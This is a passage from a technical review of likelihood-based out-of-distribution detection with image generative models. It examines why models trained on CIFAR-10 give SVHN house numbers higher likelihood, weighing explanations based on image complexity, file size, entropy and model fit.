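If the 0.941 is right, the correction hardly helps on SVHN. If it should be 0.059 and the corrected results are sound, the correction turns an almost completely inverted ranking into a good detector. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a comparable change, from 0.083 to 0.950, from correcting Glow's likelihood by compressed file size.

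For k/T = 1/2 the score is easy to interpret. The full average is the mean of the averages over the two halves of the schedule, so

CCLR = ½ [L(quiet half) − L(noisy half)].

Lowering an image's loss by the same amount at every noise level does not change this difference. CIFAR-10 images can therefore score higher on average only if their loss exceeds SVHN's by more in the low-noise half than in the high-noise half. Taken at face value, the AUROC of 0.964 means that SVHN's advantage shrinks as noise hides detail, as one would expect if smooth texture were the main cause.

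The result does not locate SVHN's advantage much more closely. The cutoff at 1/2 corresponds to noise of about 129 pixel levels and the cutoff at 1/20 to about 11, yet the AUROC changes by less than 0.02 between them. Both averages include the weight 0.5 + t/T, so the result concerns the weighted loss and doesn't show much about how many bits of likelihood each half contributes. If swapped labels caused the 0.941, the corrected AUROCs would lie between 0.036 and 0.053, and SVHN's weighted advantage would grow with the noise.

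Results from a different kind of model support the first reading and don't depend on Goodier and Campbell's signs. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) uses a variational autoencoder with several layers of latent variables, where the lower layers mostly encode local detail. Trained on CIFAR-10, the model had an AUROC of 0.083 against SVHN with its full variational bound. Dropping the image-specific information in the lowest layer raised the AUROC only to 0.097, but dropping it in the two lowest layers raised it to 0.693. The difference between that bound and the full one gave 0.811. The inversion disappeared once the bound no longer used the detail in the two lowest layers, though the separation was modest.

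Detectors can also treat the noise levels separately instead of adding them up. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) measures the size of the score at several noise levels and compares these values with those of familiar images. Goodier and Campbell report that the nearest-neighbour version of this method reaches an AUROC of 0.991 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It reaches only 0.693 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, which their own ratio separates completely.

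## Image complexity: file size, blur and cartoon-like images

A smooth image also makes a small file. A lossless format such as PNG predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the errors compactly, without training on CIFAR-10. If file size ranks images much as a model's likelihood does, the model's ranking depends mostly on the images themselves and little on what the model learned about its training set.

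Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested this idea in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve sets of 32×32 images, ranging from flat colours to random noise. They estimated each image's complexity from its losslessly compressed size. This size is an upper limit on the image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which no algorithm can compute. They compressed every image with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, left out the file headers, and divided the number of bits by 3,072, the number of colour values in each image.

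Log-likelihood fell as file size rose. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.94 for Glow and between −0.94 and −0.96 for PixelCNN++, depending on the format. It was weaker for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, between −0.75 and −0.78.

These correlations are less informative for our purpose than they look, because the twelve sets include extreme cases. PixelCNN++ has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.25 on flat colours, 1.19 on SVHN, 2.21 on CIFAR-10 test images, 2.42 on CelebA faces and 8.22 on random noise. (The unit is doubtful, since 2.21 bits per dimension would beat the best CIFAR-10 score in the table of Voleti and colleagues, but the comparison below works in any unit.) If every set has equal weight, the averages have a standard deviation of about 2.0, and random noise alone accounts for three quarters of their variance. A correlation of −0.96 then leaves a typical error of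 0.57, which is smaller than the gap of 1.02 between SVHN and CIFAR-10 but much larger than the gap of 0.21 between CIFAR-10 and CelebA. File size could therefore explain SVHN's rank well and still fail on sets whose averages are closer to CIFAR-10's.

### Complexity or contrast

In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also divided images of random noise into square blocks and replaced each block with its average, using blocks from 2 to 32 pixels wide. Glow's likelihood rose steadily with block size. They attribute the rise to complexity alone, but averaging also lowers contrast. The standard deviation is 74 levels for random pixel values but only 2.3 for the averages of 32×32 blocks, so the images turn gray as they become simpler. Filling each block with one randomly chosen pixel value would have simplified the images without reducing their contrast.

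Their flat-colour images separate the two explanations better. Each channel of the colour is drawn uniformly from the full range, so a pixel's standard deviation across images is the same 74 levels, compared with at most about 66 for CIFAR-10. The pixel-variance formula of Nalisnick and colleagues therefore predicts a lower likelihood for flat-colour images than for CIFAR-10. But under Glow, the flat-colour image has the higher likelihood in about 98% of pairs, which is consistent with its very small file size.

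### Subtracting the file size

To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed length L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A high S indicates an outlier. The score has no settings to tune apart from the choice of model and compressor. It is a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses L bits for an image in effect assigns that image a probability of 2^(−L). S therefore compares a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a general-purpose model of images.

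This example uses a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number, each with the average likelihood that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for its dataset with their Glow model. The file sizes, 1,728 bytes for the photograph and 1,152 for the house number, are invented because Serrà and colleagues list none. Multiplying by 8 bits per byte and dividing by the 3,072 dimensions of each image gives 4.50 and 3.00 bits per dimension.

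| Image | −log₂ p | L (invented) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-like photograph | 3.46 | 4.50 | −1.04 |
| SVHN-like house number | 2.39 | 3.00 | −0.61 |

The house number has the higher likelihood, but it also has the higher S, which marks it as less familiar. The model improves on the compressor by 1.04 bits per dimension for the photograph and by only 0.61 for the house number. S reverses the likelihood ranking only because the two images differ more in file size (1.50 bits per dimension) than in likelihood (1.07). If the house number's file were larger than about 1,320 bytes, S would also rank it as the more familiar image. Both images have a negative S, so the simplest cutoff that Serrà and colleagues suggest, flagging any image with S above zero, would miss the house number. A cutoff based on the scores of training images could still catch it.

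Averaging S over a whole set of images shows what the subtraction removes. Let q be the distribution of the set, H(q) its entropy and c the distribution that the compressor implies. In bits per image,

average of −log₂ p = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),
average of L = H(q) + KL(q ‖ c),
average of S = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ c).

The correction cancels the entropy term. This is the right quantity to remove, because SVHN's low entropy can lead even a perfect CIFAR-10 model to give SVHN higher likelihood. But the correction also introduces the compressor's inefficiency, KL(q ‖ c), which is harmless only if it is about equal for all datasets.

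Compression formats do not always work equally well. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rises from 0.083 to 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, PNG gives 0.841 and FLIF 0.997, but JPEG2000 gives 0.493, which is no better than guessing. A designer can choose a format without seeing any outliers by picking the one that makes the smallest files, which was almost always FLIF.

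Serrà and colleagues also report that S is more reliable with larger models. The AUROC for SVHN is 0.783 with 16 flow steps in each of Glow's three blocks and 0.950 with 32. They label both results as PNG, but 0.950 is the same as their FLIF result for the larger model, and elsewhere in the paper that model's PNG result is 0.787. The other image sets have the same mismatch. Almost all of the apparent gain on SVHN therefore seems to come from a change of compressor.

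A two-sided test on likelihood alone does fairly well on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.845. (If the likelihoods followed bell curves of equal width, a one-sided AUROC of 0.083 would become 0.848 in a two-sided test.) On CelebA the two-sided test does worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.458, because the likelihoods of faces are centred too close to those of CIFAR-10. S reaches 0.863 on CelebA.

### Which sets file size would place above CIFAR-10

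File size alone can serve as a detector, with larger files treated as more likely to be outliers. Its AUROC is the chance that an outlier has a larger file than a CIFAR-10 image. A value below 0.5 means that the outlier set should rank above CIFAR-10 in likelihood if complexity determines the ranking. FaceScrub is a second set of faces, TrafficSign contains German road signs, and TinyImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet photographs.

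| Outliers | File size | Glow likelihood | PixelCNN++ likelihood | Diffusion bound (Heng and colleagues) | Glow, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.950 |
| TrafficSign | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.599 | – | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.574 | 0.863 |
| FaceScrub | 0.452 | 0.646 | 0.643 | – | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.521 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.642 | – | 0.716 |

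File size alone gives almost exactly the same SVHN result as likelihood under the diffusion model, Glow or PixelCNN++. Images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, also have much smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, and Glow and PixelCNN++ give them higher likelihood.

File size predicts the wrong order for road signs and faces. A road sign makes a smaller file than a CIFAR-10 image in 64% of pairs, yet Glow gives it the lower likelihood in 61%. CelebA faces also tend to make smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, but all three models tend to give them lower likelihood. The diffusion model departs from the file-size order in the same direction as Glow, but by less. Heng and colleagues may have cropped the faces differently. Results from their models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA suggest the same explanation, that the faces themselves have a small advantage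 but training on CIFAR-10 outweighs it.

The last column gives a rough comparison of the two datasets at equal file size. Of two images with the same file size, the one with the higher S has the lower likelihood. An AUROC of 0.950 therefore suggests that an SVHN image usually has lower likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image of the same file size, provided that S does not vary much with file size within each dataset. On this reading, Glow does give higher likelihood to its training data when file size is equal, but the difference in complexity between the datasets hides this.

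The remaining signal is weak for photographs similar to CIFAR-10's. Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the familiar set, and Glow's S separates those from CIFAR-10's test images with an AUROC of 0.618. Part of Glow's 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect overfitting. PixelCNN++ overfits less by this measure (0.514), and its S barely detects CIFAR-100 (0.535).

### Blurred photographs in a diffusion model

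The evidence from diffusion models comes mostly from larger images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred 192 test photographs from FFHQ-256, a set of faces at 256×256 pixels, at six strengths each. Blurring raised the likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 original and blurred images, the correlation between log-likelihood and PNG file size was −0.97, meaning that smaller files tended to have higher likelihood.

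Six in seven of these images are blurred copies, so the 97% mainly reflects how strongly blur affects both quantities. A correlation among the 192 originals would be more informative about ordinary photographs, but Karczewski and colleagues give only the pooled figure. Blur also reduces contrast, as graying does, and the strongest blur leaves little of a face visible.

### Steering a sampler towards high density

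Karczewski and colleagues also looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest likelihoods. Ordinary sampling almost never produces them, for the same reason that samples of a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its centre. They therefore start with an ordinary sampler, stop it at a chosen noise level t, and remove the remaining noise with a different equation,

dy/dt = f y − g² ∇log p(y, t).

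This is the random denoising process with the noise removed and the drift unchanged, whereas the probability flow ODE also halves the score term.

In the Gaussian example from the first section, with data variance s² and noise variance n, the new equation becomes dy/dn = y/(s² + n), and its solution is

y(0) = y(n) s²/(s² + n).

The probability flow multiplies y(n) by the square root of that fraction instead, which restores the data's normal spread. The new equation shrinks the spread by a further factor of s/√(s² + n). If the noise has a standard deviation of 16 pixel levels, the result has only 24% of the normal variation on an axis of fine detail, where images vary by 4 levels. It keeps 99% on an axis of broad layout, where they vary by 100, so the output is a blurred image. Starting from much stronger noise removes the layout too and leaves a nearly blank picture.

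For Gaussian data, this procedure finds the most probable clean image given the noisy one, up to a small error at the lowest noise level. For real images, Karczewski and colleagues derive an exact equation that applies when the most probable image changes smoothly with the noise level. The equation contains third derivatives and a matrix inverse, and each step on CIFAR-10 would require at least 6,000 times as much computation as one evaluation of the score, so they use the Gaussian version as an approximation. The approximation works well in practice. At each noise level they tried on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image had a higher likelihood than its output.

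The table lists the average likelihoods of generated images under five pixel models, computed with the probability flow and given in bits per dimension. The last column shows the most extreme setting of the new sampler. Values can fall below zero because the density at a single point has no upper limit.

| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on the variational bound | 4.17 | 0.24 |
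| CIFAR-10, trained for image quality | 4.55 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

On the larger images, low starting noise produced blurry pictures, and moderate noise produced cartoon-like ones with clear outlines and flat areas of colour. None of the training sets contains cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates a compressed code instead of pixels, behaved similarly when asked for photographs. The Gaussian calculation explains the blur but not the cartoons, because a linear denoiser cannot keep an edge sharp while removing the texture beside it.

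The CIFAR-10 model trained on the bound scores high-density images 3.93 bits per dimension above its ordinary samples. A Gaussian fitted to the data could give no image an advantage above 0.72, so the higher density of plain images depends on the network's nonlinearity. Karczewski and colleagues also found that, on generated CIFAR-10 images, their likelihood estimate for the random denoising process correlated above 0.99 with the probability-flow likelihood. The two densities of one network therefore rank such images almost identically, which makes it less likely that SVHN's advantage depends on which density is used. But the models generated all these images, and the experiments did not include SVHN.

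### Changing density to change detail

A correlation dominated by blurred copies doesn't show that density and detail go together in realistic images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, approach this from the other side by setting the density and looking at the resulting image. If u is the ordinary velocity of the flow and b the rate at which log-density should change along the path, the new velocity is

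ũ = u + [(∇·u + b) / ‖∇log p‖²] ∇log p.

This velocity is the closest to u of all those that produce the rate b. Setting b = −∇·u recovers the ordinary sampler. Pushing b too far leads to nonsense, so b is chosen to keep the image at a fixed quantile of log-density, such as the 99th percentile, at every noise level. Images are smooth at high quantiles and richly textured at low ones, while the subject stays recognisable.

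An older and simpler way to remove detail is to scale down the random noise from which the flow starts. The 2025 paper derives a condition under which this also raises the density of the finished image. The condition held for 97% of the starting points tested with a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and for all those tested with a 512×512 ImageNet model.

For the ImageNet model, the correlation between negative log-density and PNG size reached at most 84%, which leaves about 29% of the variance unexplained. The correlation was highest at an intermediate noise level, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.7, rather than for nearly clean images. This model works on compressed codes, so its noise levels do not correspond directly to those of a pixel model. Log-density also varied by class, and its distributions for foxes and whistles were clearly different. An image's subject can therefore affect its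 likelihood, possibly because some subjects typically have more detail than others.

### Common subjects and likely images

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, wanted to generate rare kinds of images and considered using a diffusion model's likelihood to identify them. They rejected it because it disagreed with human judgment and with several common measures of how many other images lie close to a given one. This casts doubt on the common interpretation of high likelihood as a sign that the training set contains many similar images.

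They instead use features from an image classifier. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and define an image's hardness score as its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian of its own class. A photograph of a dog in an unusual pose gets a high score even if it has a plain background, which would raise its likelihood in pixel space.

Sehwag and colleagues note that a diffusion model gives only an approximate likelihood, which might explain the disagreement. Later results on image detail make this explanation less convincing. Karczewski and colleagues used the probability flow and still found that smoother images get higher likelihood. Guth and colleagues found much the same for ImageNet images.

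Their network outputs the density directly, without a probability flow. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, give the underlying identity for noise of any covariance. For independent noise of variance n on each of d pixel values, it reduces to

∂/∂n [−log p(y, n)] = E[ d/2n − ‖y − x‖²/2n² | y ],

where y is the noisy image and x the clean one. The network learns this rate of change together with the usual score, which ties the densities at all noise levels to one another. Under very heavy noise the density is almost exactly a known Gaussian, and this fixes the remaining constant. The calculation involves no path from image to noise and no random estimate of a divergence, so errors in those two steps cannot explain the high probability of plain images.

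### Correcting a CIFAR-10 diffusion model

Goodier and Campbell corrected a CIFAR-10 diffusion model's likelihoods for image complexity, using the model's own loss at low noise levels instead of file size. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because it is unclear whether the uncorrected likelihoods were higher for SVHN or for CIFAR-10.

A simpler test would be to subtract file size from a diffusion model's bound. File sizes do not depend on the model, and the difference in file size between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is large enough to reverse Glow's ranking of the two datasets. It should also reverse a diffusion model's ranking, at least on average, if SVHN's advantage in bits is no larger than under Glow. Heng and colleagues do not report that advantage.

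One could also pair each house number with a CIFAR-10 photograph of the same file size and compare their bounds. If the house number still had the higher bound in most pairs, file size alone would not explain the inversion. The house number has the smaller file in 92% of random pairs, so the matched pairs would mostly combine unusually detailed house numbers with unusually plain photographs.

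## Whether a better density fit makes the ranking worse

Diffusion models fit CIFAR-10 much better than Glow does, yet those tested so far give SVHN the higher likelihood about as consistently as Glow. It isn't clear how an even better fit would affect this ranking. A model that learns features specific to CIFAR-10 objects, such as frogs and trucks, should assign less probability to SVHN's house numbers. But a model that gets better at predicting pixels from their neighbours should also assign higher likelihood to SVHN images, whose pixels are easier to predict.

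### Code length as entropy plus mismatch

An ideal compressor built from a model p needs −log₂ p(x) bits for an image x, so a dataset's average bits per dimension is also its average code length. Write C for the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, S for that of SVHN images and p for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The two code lengths are

L(C) = H(C) + KL(C ‖ p),
L(S) = H(S) + KL(S ‖ p).

Here H is the entropy, and the divergence is the mismatch cost of using p instead of a perfect model. SVHN has the higher average log-likelihood when L(S) < L(C), which rearranges to

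KL(S ‖ p) − KL(C ‖ p) < H(C) − H(S).

SVHN's entropy is lower than CIFAR-10's, and the ranking inverts if this difference is larger than SVHN's extra mismatch. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) proposed this explanation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, but they did not measure the entropy or the mismatch, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The condition concerns averages, while AUROC compares pairs of individual images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem connect the two with Chebyshev's inequality. If μ = L(C) − L(S) is positive and σ² is the sum of the two datasets' variances in log-likelihood, a random SVHN image has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². This bound is weak. Glow's AUROC of 0.088 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations of a single dataset, or 1.35σ, which gives a lower bound of 45% of pairs, when the actual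 figure is 91%. But the formula shows that the spread matters as much as the gap, so a better model that halved both would leave the ranking unchanged.

### The accounts for Glow

The Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues almost give the values of the terms in the equation. SVHN images take 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow and 2.057 under a Glow trained on SVHN, so using the wrong model adds about 0.33. The two datasets differ by about 1.41 when each is scored by the Glow trained on it, and subtracting the 0.33 leaves the observed gap of 1.075.

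| Quantity | Bits per dimension | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | Upper limit |
| Entropy of SVHN | 2.057 | Upper limit |
| SVHN's mismatch under the CIFAR-10 Glow | 0.332 | Lower limit |
| Entropy difference | 1.407 | Neither |
| Gap between the code lengths | 1.075 | Measured |

The first two are upper limits because a trained Glow always uses more bits than its own dataset's entropy. SVHN's mismatch under the CIFAR-10 model is 0.332 plus the SVHN Glow's excess bits, so 0.332 is a lower limit. The entropy difference equals 1.407 only if both Glows have the same excess.

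The best diffusion model of Li and colleagues encodes CIFAR-10 test images in 2.35 bits per dimension, so CIFAR-10's entropy is at most about 2.35. The Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues therefore uses at least 1.11 bits per dimension more than necessary on CIFAR-10, which exceeds the whole gap between its CIFAR-10 and SVHN results. If SVHN's entropy were near 2.057, the true entropy difference would be below 0.3, and most of SVHN's advantage would come from Glow's poor fit to CIFAR-10. More probably, the Glow trained on SVHN also uses many more bits than necessary, and the true difference lies somewhere between 0.3 and Glow's gap, though nobody knows where.

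### Raising SVHN's entropy

Adding noise to the images is one way to test the entropy term without changing the model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. A Glow trained on CelebA behaved the same way.

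Their first theorem gives a minimum code length for the noisy images. In bits per dimension, with the noise's standard deviation σ in pixel levels, it is

L(S + noise) ≥ ½ log₂(2^(2H(S)) + 2πe σ²).

By this reference's own calculation from Glow's numbers, the right-hand side reaches CIFAR-10's 3.464 at σ = 2.5 if SVHN's entropy is 2.057, and at σ = 2.7 however low that entropy is. Noise above 2.7 levels must therefore end the inversion of the averages. If Kim and Yoon's pixels run from 0 to 1, their 0.01 is about 2.6 levels, which agrees well with this calculation. A model that fits CIFAR-10 better would need less noise to end the inversion, and 1.2 levels would be enough for one that encodes CIFAR-10 in 2.35 bits per dimension.

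This experiment does not provide a way to detect outliers, because it adds noise only to images already known to be outliers. The noise also raises the mismatch as well as the entropy, because the model was trained on clean photographs, which include few noisy house numbers.

### What a better fit changes

Published CIFAR-10 scores for diffusion models have improved by more than a bit per dimension since 2020. Most of the figures here come from the comparison Li and colleagues published in 2025.

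| Diffusion model | CIFAR-10 test images, bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3.70 |
| Song and colleagues | 2.99 |
| Nichol and Dhariwal | 2.94 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* | 2.80 |
| *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* | 2.56 |
| Kingma and colleagues | 2.65, or 2.49 with augmented training images |
| Li and colleagues, Laplacian pyramid | 2.36 |
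| Li and colleagues, wavelets | 2.35 |

Some of these are variational bounds and others probability-flow likelihoods, so small differences mean little.

CIFAR-10's entropy is fixed, so every gain in the table is a reduction in KL(C ‖ p), apart from any tightening of the bound. If SVHN's code length stayed the same, a better fit to CIFAR-10 would shrink SVHN's advantage. With Glow's SVHN code length of 2.389, the advantage would be gone by the time CIFAR-10's reached 2.35. The average gap widens only if SVHN's code length falls by more than CIFAR-10's.

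The CIFAR-10 score puts almost no constraint on that. Take any CIFAR-10 model p and mix in a small share of a model r trained on SVHN:

p′ = 0.999 p + 0.001 r.

Since p′ is at least 0.999 p everywhere, CIFAR-10's code length rises by at most 0.0014 bits per image. Since p′ is also at least 0.001 r everywhere, SVHN's code length is at most 10 bits per image above its length under r, or 0.003 bits per dimension. With Nalisnick and colleagues' SVHN Glow as r, SVHN's code length would be at most 2.06 bits per dimension. A model could also divide its density on all house numbers by 2^3072, which would add a full bit per dimension to SVHN's code length without worsening CIFAR-10's score, as long as CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. SVHN's actual code length depends on how the network generalises.

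Comparisons between older models don't show a consistent effect of fit. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà and colleagues report that their Glow and PixelCNN++ matched the published CIFAR-10 scores, which Li and colleagues list as 3.35 and 2.92 bits per dimension. PixelCNN++ fits better by 0.43, yet both models have an AUROC of 0.083 against SVHN. Schirrmeister and colleagues found PixelCNN++ slightly less inverted than Glow, with an AUROC of 0.126 against 0.088. Among the continuous flows of Voleti and colleagues, the worse-fitting ones were slightly more inverted. But on Fashion-MNIST, replacing Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers made the fit much worse and the ranking much better. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN hardly changed while Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

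AUROCs also vary among models that fit about equally well. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) compares versions of the same model with similar likelihoods, trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST. PixelCNN++ scored 0.076 with dropout and 0.105 without it. Glow scored 0.122 with one optimizer and 0.197 with another. A change of about 0.05 between two diffusion models would therefore be poor evidence that a difference in fit caused it.

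### Cascaded diffusion models

Li and colleagues come closest to testing better-fitting diffusion models on SVHN. They split an image into a coarse version and the remaining detail, then train one diffusion model on the coarse version and another on the detail given the coarse version. An ordinary cascade has no simple likelihood, because many combinations of intermediate images could lead to the same final image. They avoid this problem by using volume-preserving splits, as Voleti and colleagues did for their flows.

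They tried two splits. The wavelet version divides 2×2 patches much as those flows do, turning a CIFAR-10 image into a 16×16 picture with three channels and a 16×16 array of detail with nine channels. The Laplacian-pyramid version subtracts an enlarged copy of the coarse picture from the original and keeps the difference at full size. This turns 3,072 numbers into 3,840, so a density over the parts need not integrate to one over actual images, and the model's 2.36 bits per dimension is a less reliable likelihood than the wavelet model's 2.35. Lossless coders built from the two models needed 2.40 and 2.37 bits per dimension, which supports both figures.

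As a control, Li and colleagues trained a cascade on the usual shrunken copies of the image, with the same architecture but a looser bound. The table lists its results with the other models'.

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, constant | AUROC, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade | 3.20 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Variational Diffusion Model (Kingma and colleagues) | 2.49 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
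| Laplacian pyramid | 2.36 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wavelets | 2.35 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A better fit goes with better detection here, but these AUROCs don't show whether the inversion has gone. They come from the two-sided typicality test, which flags images with unusually high or unusually low likelihood without distinguishing between them.

The constant column shows why this matters. Li and colleagues define this set in their appendix as a single image with every value zero, which is mid-gray on a scale from −1 to 1. Glow gives flat gray images extremely high likelihood, so a one-sided test misses them completely, and Glow scores 0.0 in Li and colleagues' comparison table. Under a two-sided test, an equally extreme inversion scores a perfect 1.0. Uniform noise gets very low likelihood, so both tests catch it.

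### Working back to a one-sided AUROC

For bell curves of equal width, the two-sided AUROC is a² + (1 − a)², where a is the one-sided value. Since a and 1 − a give the same result, each two-sided value corresponds to two possible one-sided values. The conversions below are this reference's own calculation.

| Model | Two-sided AUROC on SVHN | One-sided, if SVHN is less likely | One-sided, if SVHN is more likely |
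|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Diffusion Model | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Laplacian pyramid | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Wavelets | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The rise from 0.53 to 0.74 could thus reflect a one-sided score that improved from 0.62 to 0.85, or an inversion that deepened from 0.38 to 0.15. The ranking could also have flipped between one model and the next. Heng and colleagues' badly inverted model, which has a one-sided score of 0.091, would score about 0.83 on this test, higher than any model in the table.

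How far can one trust the formula? Two sources report both kinds of AUROC for the same model, which allows a check.

| Model, training set and outliers | One-sided | Two-sided, predicted | Two-sided, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.083 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.083 | 0.848 | 0.832 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.621 | 0.529 | 0.458 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10, TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.689 |
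| PixelCNN++ with dropout, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.076 | 0.859 | 0.831 |
| Glow (RMSProp), Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.197 | 0.684 | 0.481 |

The formula works well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and badly for some other pairs, probably because it assumes that the likelihoods of the familiar images and the outliers have equal widths. If the outliers' likelihoods are less spread out than the familiar images', they can all lie close to the centre, and the two-sided AUROC then drops below 0.5, which the formula can never produce. The ordinary cascade's 0.43 is below 0.5, so the widths must have differed for at least one of Li and colleagues' own models.

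The ambiguity remains if the two bell curves have different widths, though the numbers change. If SVHN's curve is 0.7 times as wide as CIFAR-10's, 0.53 corresponds to a one-sided value of 0.73 or 0.27, and 0.74 corresponds to 0.86 or 0.14.

Other measurements make the inverted reading more plausible. A one-sided 0.15 for the wavelet model would lie between the 0.091 of Heng and colleagues and the 0.180 of Liu and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues saw the same order. But the Variational Diffusion Model's 0.38 would then be an outlier. That model fits CIFAR-10 better than Heng and colleagues' network by at least 0.45 bits per dimension and would be far less inverted, so fit alone could not explain how strong the inversion is.

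Sampling error may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues estimated each image's bound from 20 random draws, and report that more draws only improve detection. Random error makes the two datasets' bounds overlap more and, if their distributions are about equally wide, pulls a two-sided AUROC towards 0.5. This effect could be stronger for one model than for another. The origin of the 0.53 is also unclear. According to a note to the table, results for existing models come from the literature, but the note gives no source for this one.

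### Figures that use different scores

Li and colleagues' comparison also lists Glow at 0.24 and PixelCNN++ at 0.32 on SVHN, which makes 0.74 look like a large advance. Both are one-sided figures from Du and Mordatch (2019), who ranked the images by log-likelihood in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2020) repeated them in *Autoregressive Score Matching* beside a 0.68 for their own model, for which they used another statistic, the sum of the model's estimated scores over all pixel values. Li and colleagues' SVHN row therefore mixes at least three statistics.

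By the formula, Du and Mordatch's Glow would score about 0.64 on a two-sided test, well above the Variational Diffusion Model's 0.53. Serrà and colleagues' Glow has a measured score of 0.845, higher than even the wavelet model's 0.74, although it fits CIFAR-10 worse by a full bit per dimension. Its score is high because its ranking is so thoroughly inverted.

### The missing measurement

Li and colleagues could settle the question for their models by reporting the average bits per dimension on SVHN, which neither their paper nor its appendix gives. For the wavelet model, an average below 2.35 would show that SVHN still has the higher likelihood. SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057, so the average would be below 2.35 if the mismatch between the model and SVHN added less than 0.29. If the entropy is lower, the mismatch could add more, possibly much more, and the average would still be below 2.35.

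No one appears to have published SVHN code lengths under several CIFAR-10 diffusion models, or under one model at different sizes or stages of training. Heng et al. and Ding et al. each plot a histogram for one network. Serrà et al. varied the size of their Glow model, but they report only the complexity-corrected score for the smaller versions.

The two CIFAR-10 networks that Nichol and Dhariwal released would make a good start, because they differ mainly in the training loss. Scoring the same CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with both networks, at the same noise levels, would show whether SVHN's code length falls by more or less than the 0.23 bits per dimension that separate the networks on CIFAR-10. Saved checkpoints from a single training run would be better, because only the fit would change. Either way, the results would have to include the average and spread of the code lengths for each dataset,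 and the one-sided AUROC.

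## Whether the fault lies in the model, in pixel space or in the test

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when a CIFAR-10 model gives SVHN images the higher likelihood. Some think the model's density is wrong on house numbers, which calls for a better model. Others think low density is a poor sign of unfamiliarity even under a perfect model, which calls for a different score. A third group would keep density as the test but measure it on learned image features instead of pixels.

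### The case against the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to estimation error. They argue that one would not expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, however many one collected. If so, the supports of the two distributions (the sets of images they can produce) do not overlap, and the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every SVHN image and positive at every CIFAR-10 image. Flagging low-density images would then give an AUROC of 1 with a perfect model, so a model with an AUROC of 0.091 must have the density badly wrong.

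Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who attribute the inversion to SVHN's lower entropy, accept this step. Their account assumes that the supports of the two datasets' distributions overlap, because otherwise a perfect CIFAR-10 model would have an infinite mismatch with SVHN, which no difference in entropy could offset. Since trained models give SVHN finite likelihoods, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

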